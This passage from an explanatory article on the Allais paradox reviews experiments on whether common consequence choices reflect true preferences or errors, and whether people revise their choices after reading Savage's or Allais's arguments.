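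These estimates come from comparing experiments in which the features didn't vary independently. For example, very large prizes were always imaginary and usually came with Allais's own probabilities. The estimates are therefore less reliable than those from an experiment that changes one feature at a time.

The Allais paradox depends heavily on the design of the experiment, and in that sense Blavatskyy and colleagues are right to conclude that it is a "fragile" finding. But it is very reliable under some conditions. In all 14 experiments in their preprint that used Allais's probabilities, plain lists and top prizes above $1 million, the Allais pattern was significantly more common than the reverse.

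McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, reanalysed the 81 published experiments and found a similar contrast. In the 34 that used Allais's probabilities, the Allais pattern was more common than the reverse pattern by an average of 17.4 percentage points. In the other 47, the reverse pattern was more common by about 3 points.

This is a bigger problem for the theories economists built to explain the paradox than for the paradox itself. McGranaghan and colleagues show that the leading alternatives to expected utility theory, with their usual settings, predict an Allais preference at every combination of probabilities.

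### Are these preferences or errors?

Mistakes that are more common in one choice than in the other can look like the effect or its reversal. McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking 2,102 online participants how large the top prize would have to be to make the riskier option as good as the safer one. A person who follows expected utility theory gives the same answer in both choices, while a person with an Allais preference names a larger prize in the first. If the errors in individual answers average zero, the average difference between the two answers is still accurate.

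Participants made these valuations by choosing between the two options at a series of top prizes that rose in $1 steps. One in five received a bonus based on a randomly selected decision. The economists varied the chance that G pays its top prize from 30% to 90% (it is 10 in 11 in Allais's problem) and the chance of playing G from 10% to 80% (it is 11% in Allais's problem).

When G had an 80% or 90% chance of paying, participants on average showed a small Allais preference. As that chance fell, this changed to a substantial reverse preference, while the chance of playing G made little difference. In one version, G had a 50% chance of paying, participants had a 20% chance of playing it, and the middle prize was $15. On average, they asked for a top prize of $29 in the first choice and $33 in the second. A 50% chance divides the probability equally between the best and worst prizes, so this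 result agrees with the reversals that Starmer and Blavatskyy found.

McGranaghan and colleagues tentatively suggest that people care about their total chance of winning something as well as how much they might win. This could explain why people like R1, which offers a chance at a bigger prize and keeps much of the safer option's chance of winning.

The same participants then made ordinary choices, and these showed the same overall pattern. The economists had selected top prizes at which errors in opposite directions would roughly cancel out. They found that errors affected the first choice more than the second, even though S1 is certain. The measured common consequence preference also varied widely between individuals, but the economists estimated that only 31% of this variation reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise.

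Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, question whether valuation errors average out. Earlier research often found that people's valuations were biased compared with their choices. McGranaghan and colleagues reply that both valuations use the same list of prizes, so a bias that affects both equally would cancel out in the difference between them.

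Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 115 students in Zurich to choose from each of 18 pairs of gambles 11 times. They recorded how long each answer took and paid the students for one randomly selected choice. For the pairs that tested the common ratio and common consequence effects, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

Their method relies on the finding that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. They count the choices a student has made within each possible response time, such as three seconds. If the student has chosen S1 at least as often as R1 by every cut-off, and more often by some, they infer that the student really prefers S1. This inference holds for a wide range of models of error, without assuming that errors are symmetric, but it still assumes the link between response time and strength of preference. If S1 leads at some cut-offs and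 R1 at others, the method gives no answer.

The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases. The economists tested three sets of common consequence gambles, using only students whose preferences the method could identify in both choices:

| Set | Students | Preferred R1 | Preferred R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | 84 | 36.9% | 52.4% |
| V | 90 | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| VI | 93 | 34.4% | 52.7% |

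The Allais pattern was significantly more common than the reverse in sets IV and VI, by 15 and 18 points (the gap between the last two columns). There was no effect in set V. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that errors can't explain the common consequence effect. Errors also seemed slightly less common in their data when one option was certain, though this comparison included common ratio gambles. McGranaghan and colleagues found the opposite.

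The two groups disagree more about how to measure preferences than about the common consequence effect. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the prizes are 17 and 23 Swiss francs, and gamble G has a 75% chance of paying its top prize. McGranaghan and colleagues also found an Allais preference at a similar chance, 80%, and found the reverse preference at chances well below 75%.

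## Do people change their answers when the arguments are explained?

Savage gave the Allais pattern when Allais put the problem to him at a conference in Paris in May 1952, but later abandoned it after working through his ticket table. "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error," he wrote. He accepted that preferences are subjective and so can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

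*On rereading Savage* (2021) treats this episode as a sign that the axioms can correct people's preferences. But a person who notices the same clash could keep both answers and give up the axiom. Savage and the economist Milton Friedman argued in 1952 that the axioms are too appealing for people to break deliberately. If they were right, people who give the Allais pattern should change their answers once they understand the axiom.

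Ordinary choice experiments can't test this prediction because, as Chris Starmer pointed out in 2005, people may obey a rule without accepting it, or accept it and still break it. An experimenter also has to find out what people think of the rule.

### Two written arguments

In an early attempt to test this in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to provoke violations of several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their choices. The method's weakness is that people may give in during the discussion just to agree with the experimenter.

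In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 subjects Allais's questions, with imaginary prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Subjects who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, while those who obeyed it read an argument for the Allais pattern. Everyone then answered the questions again.

Savage used his ticket table to argue that the two problems differ only on tickets that pay the same whichever option is chosen, so anyone who takes the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other has given two different answers to the same question.

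Allais argued that the value of a ticket depends on what the other tickets pay. In the first choice, a person can have a fortune for certain, and a single losing ticket destroys that security. In the second choice, they will probably win nothing whatever they do, so they have no security to protect and may as well accept a slightly lower chance of the larger prize. Allais called this interaction between outcomes complementarity. In a passage that Blavatskyy and colleagues quote, he noted that one chance in 100 of winning nothing has only a weak effect in the second choice.

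Few of Slovic and Tversky's 29 subjects changed their answers, and violating Savage's principle remained the most common response. In a second experiment, they also asked people how strongly they agreed with the arguments. Economists have often cited this work as evidence against Savage, but the first experiment's sample was very small, and the subjects had no money at stake.

### A larger test with real payoffs

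Economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test online with 147 subjects. They showed each gamble as a strip of 100 numbered tickets, with tickets 26 to 100 paying the same under both options. They paid each subject for one randomly selected decision out of 32, and subjects earned about €13 on average, including €5 for taking part.

As in the original experiment, each person read only the argument against their own first answers. The economists told them that they were under no obligation to follow it. The published figures give these results:

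| First answers | Argument read | People | Consistent afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the theory | Allais's | 87 | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Either violation | Savage's | 60 | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Everyone | | 147 | 86 | 50 | 11 |

The violation rate stayed at about 41% because 32 people stopped violating the principle and 33 started. At first, the two kinds of violation were about equally common, so there was no common consequence effect. After the arguments there was a large one, with 50 Allais patterns and 11 reverse patterns.

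Savage's argument persuaded 32 of its 60 readers (53%), while Allais's persuaded 31 of 87 (36%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The economists nevertheless conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people switched from consistent answers to the Allais pattern and only 16 switched the other way. That comparison doesn't account for how many more people read Allais's argument.

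Savage's argument persuaded an especially large share of the people who had first given the reverse pattern, so a fairer comparison leaves them out. Of those who first gave the Allais pattern, 16 switched to consistent answers, 17 kept the pattern, and up to nine more may have moved to the reverse pattern. Savage's argument therefore persuaded between 38% and 48% of this group, which is still no lower than the 36% for Allais's. The count of 31 against 16 shows which way the group moved overall, but it doesn't measure which argument was more persuasive.

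Some of these people would have changed an answer even without reading an argument. The students in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' study often answered the same question differently when they saw it again, and the Osnabrück experiment had no group that answered twice without reading one. Random changes can't explain the success of Allais's argument, because they should have produced the Allais pattern and its reverse about equally often. Of the 33 people who abandoned consistent answers, 31 moved to the Allais pattern.

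The success of Savage's argument is harder to separate from chance. Changing either answer turns a violation into a consistent pair, so someone whose violation was a slip could correct it on the second attempt without being persuaded. The 53% figure may therefore overstate the argument's force.

### Were people just following advice?

Subjects may also have switched to please the experimenters. The Osnabrück economists reply that people who only wanted to please would have followed both arguments at the same rate. That isn't quite right, because subjects who began with consistent answers may have been surer of them, so fewer would have switched under the same pressure.

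Better evidence comes from a doctoral thesis at the same university, which compared people who read only the argument against their answer with people who read the arguments for and against it. The two groups were equally likely to switch. If people had just been doing as they were told, also reading an argument for their original answer should have changed how often they switched.

The new imbalance between the two patterns has a simpler cause, which is that nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern, because the economists know of none. Allais's argument moved people into the Allais pattern, while Savage's moved people out of both. Even if the two arguments were equally persuasive, this design would tend to produce a common consequence effect. The economists acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether either argument would persuade anyone at all.

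The result counts against the strong form of Savage's prediction. At least 17 people kept the Allais pattern after reading Savage's argument, and 31 adopted it after reading Allais's. However, those 31 never read the reply to Allais's argument, and some might have changed back if they had.

### Choosing a rule before choosing gambles

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They then showed them gambles that might lead them to break those rules.

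Coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves. Their decision could affect their pay, so they had a reason to select only rules they agreed with. The independence axiom was one of six standard axioms on offer, and 83% of subjects selected it.

The subjects then chose between actual gambles. Three pairs of questions tested the independence axiom, and 75% of those who had selected it broke it at least once. Selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it.

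Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each subject the rule beside the choices that broke it. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. The economists had also offered the opposite of each axiom to check whether people would go along with any rule. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers one gamble to another must reverse that preference when both are mixed with a third. Only 14% of subjects selected this rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck later repeated the test of independence and its opposite online with 500 people.

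The table shows how people dealt with each conflict. The percentages are shares of violations, not of people, because one person could break a rule several times.

| Rule | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
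| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and the independence axiom were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck found a stronger tendency to change choices when they pooled all six axioms they tested, and they conclude that violations are often mistakes.

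The evidence for independence itself is weak. Almost half of the conflicts remained, though some subjects may have been tired, since they faced six conflicts on average and tended to leave more of the later ones alone. The online results are more damaging, because people's revisions did not depend on whether the rule they had selected made sense. People who had selected the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had selected independence did, although far fewer people selected the opposite rule to begin with.

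The online study also provides little evidence that careful thinkers are more likely to correct their choices. Participants who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, changed their choices in 27% of conflicts, compared with 36% for those who scored below average. They dropped the axiom in 30% of conflicts, compared with 17% for the lower scorers.

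None of the three independence tests was Allais's common consequence problem, though one was a common ratio problem. The closest match, which Nielsen and Rehbeck describe in their online appendix, tested a separate axiom called branch independence. Under this axiom, replacing one common consequence with another should not change the choice, which is the claim Allais disputed. Their question replaced an 80% chance of nothing with an 80% chance of $15. Of the 22 people who had selected this axiom and broke it, 12 changed their choices to fit, nine left the conflict in place and nobody dropped the axiom. That is the best result for Savage in the study, but it comes from very few people, and neither problem included a certain prize, so Allais's argument about security hardly applies.

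### Do the experiments conflict?

On one measure, Savage gets more support from the experiment by the Osnabrück economists, who side with Allais, than from the Ohio experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, who side with Savage. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of violators in Osnabrück, while people in Ohio changed their choices to fit the axiom in only 34% of independence violations.

The studies reached different conclusions mainly because they treated people who had obeyed the axiom differently. In Osnabrück, these people read an argument for breaking it and had a chance to do so. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not let people revise choices that already fitted the axiom, so revisions could hardly do anything except reduce violations. If the Osnabrück economists had also left the people who obeyed the axiom alone, and those people's answers had stayed the same, violations would have fallen from 41% to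 19%.

The experiments also asked about different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked what people think of independence as a general rule for unspecified gambles, while Slovic and Tversky asked about a particular case. A person can like the rule and still want an exception when one option guarantees a fortune, so the two results are compatible.

Later work has made it harder to treat violations of independence as simple mistakes. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the Ohio data one axiom at a time. It confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found no evidence that they see breaking independence or branch independence as a mistake. Its new experiment, with 451 participants, concerned a different axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) also asked people about both axioms and gambles and let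 them revise their answers. Where the answers could be clearly interpreted, about 70% of violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Another possibility, Bayle and colleagues suggest, is that people don't recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, simpler explanations might produce more corrections. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke such violations into steps small enough to be self-evident and showed them to 596 Cornell students who had made imaginary retirement investments. On average, the students' reconsidered choices fitted almost all the axioms of expected utility theory better than before. Conlisk's staged version of the Allais problem, which removed the common consequence effect without any argument, also suggests that people respond to the axiom more readily when they can see how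 it applies.

Experience may change people's choices when arguments don't, but it doesn't always make those choices more consistent with Savage's axioms. James Cox and David Grether (1996) found that competition and feedback in a market could eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience could also create new violations, depending on the kind of experience.

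### Can persuasion settle what is rational?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa (2010) proposes judging whether a choice is rational by showing people what they have done and explaining the principle they have broken. The choice was a mistake by their own standards if they regret it, and rational for them if they stand by it. By this test, the 16 Osnabrück subjects who gave up the Allais pattern had made a mistake, and the 17 who kept it had not.

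Gilboa recognises that a person who keeps the Allais pattern because they didn't understand the explanation also passes this test. Mongin recommends a stricter approach, asking subjects for the reasons behind their choices, which some of Allais's followers tried in the 1970s. An experimenter can use these reasons to identify people who reason well, and then give special weight to the rules those people endorse. But it is difficult to decide who reasons well without assuming that Savage or Allais is right.

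The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2004) rejects the whole approach, arguing that philosophical debate alone should determine how people ought to choose. Psychologists identify biases by comparing behaviour with a standard, and they could not do this if the standard were itself drawn from behaviour. His objection applies to both sides. If every subject had switched to S1 and S2, it would show that Savage's argument is persuasive, but people can also be persuaded by bad rules. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants changed their choices to fit a rule that required them to reverse their own preferences.
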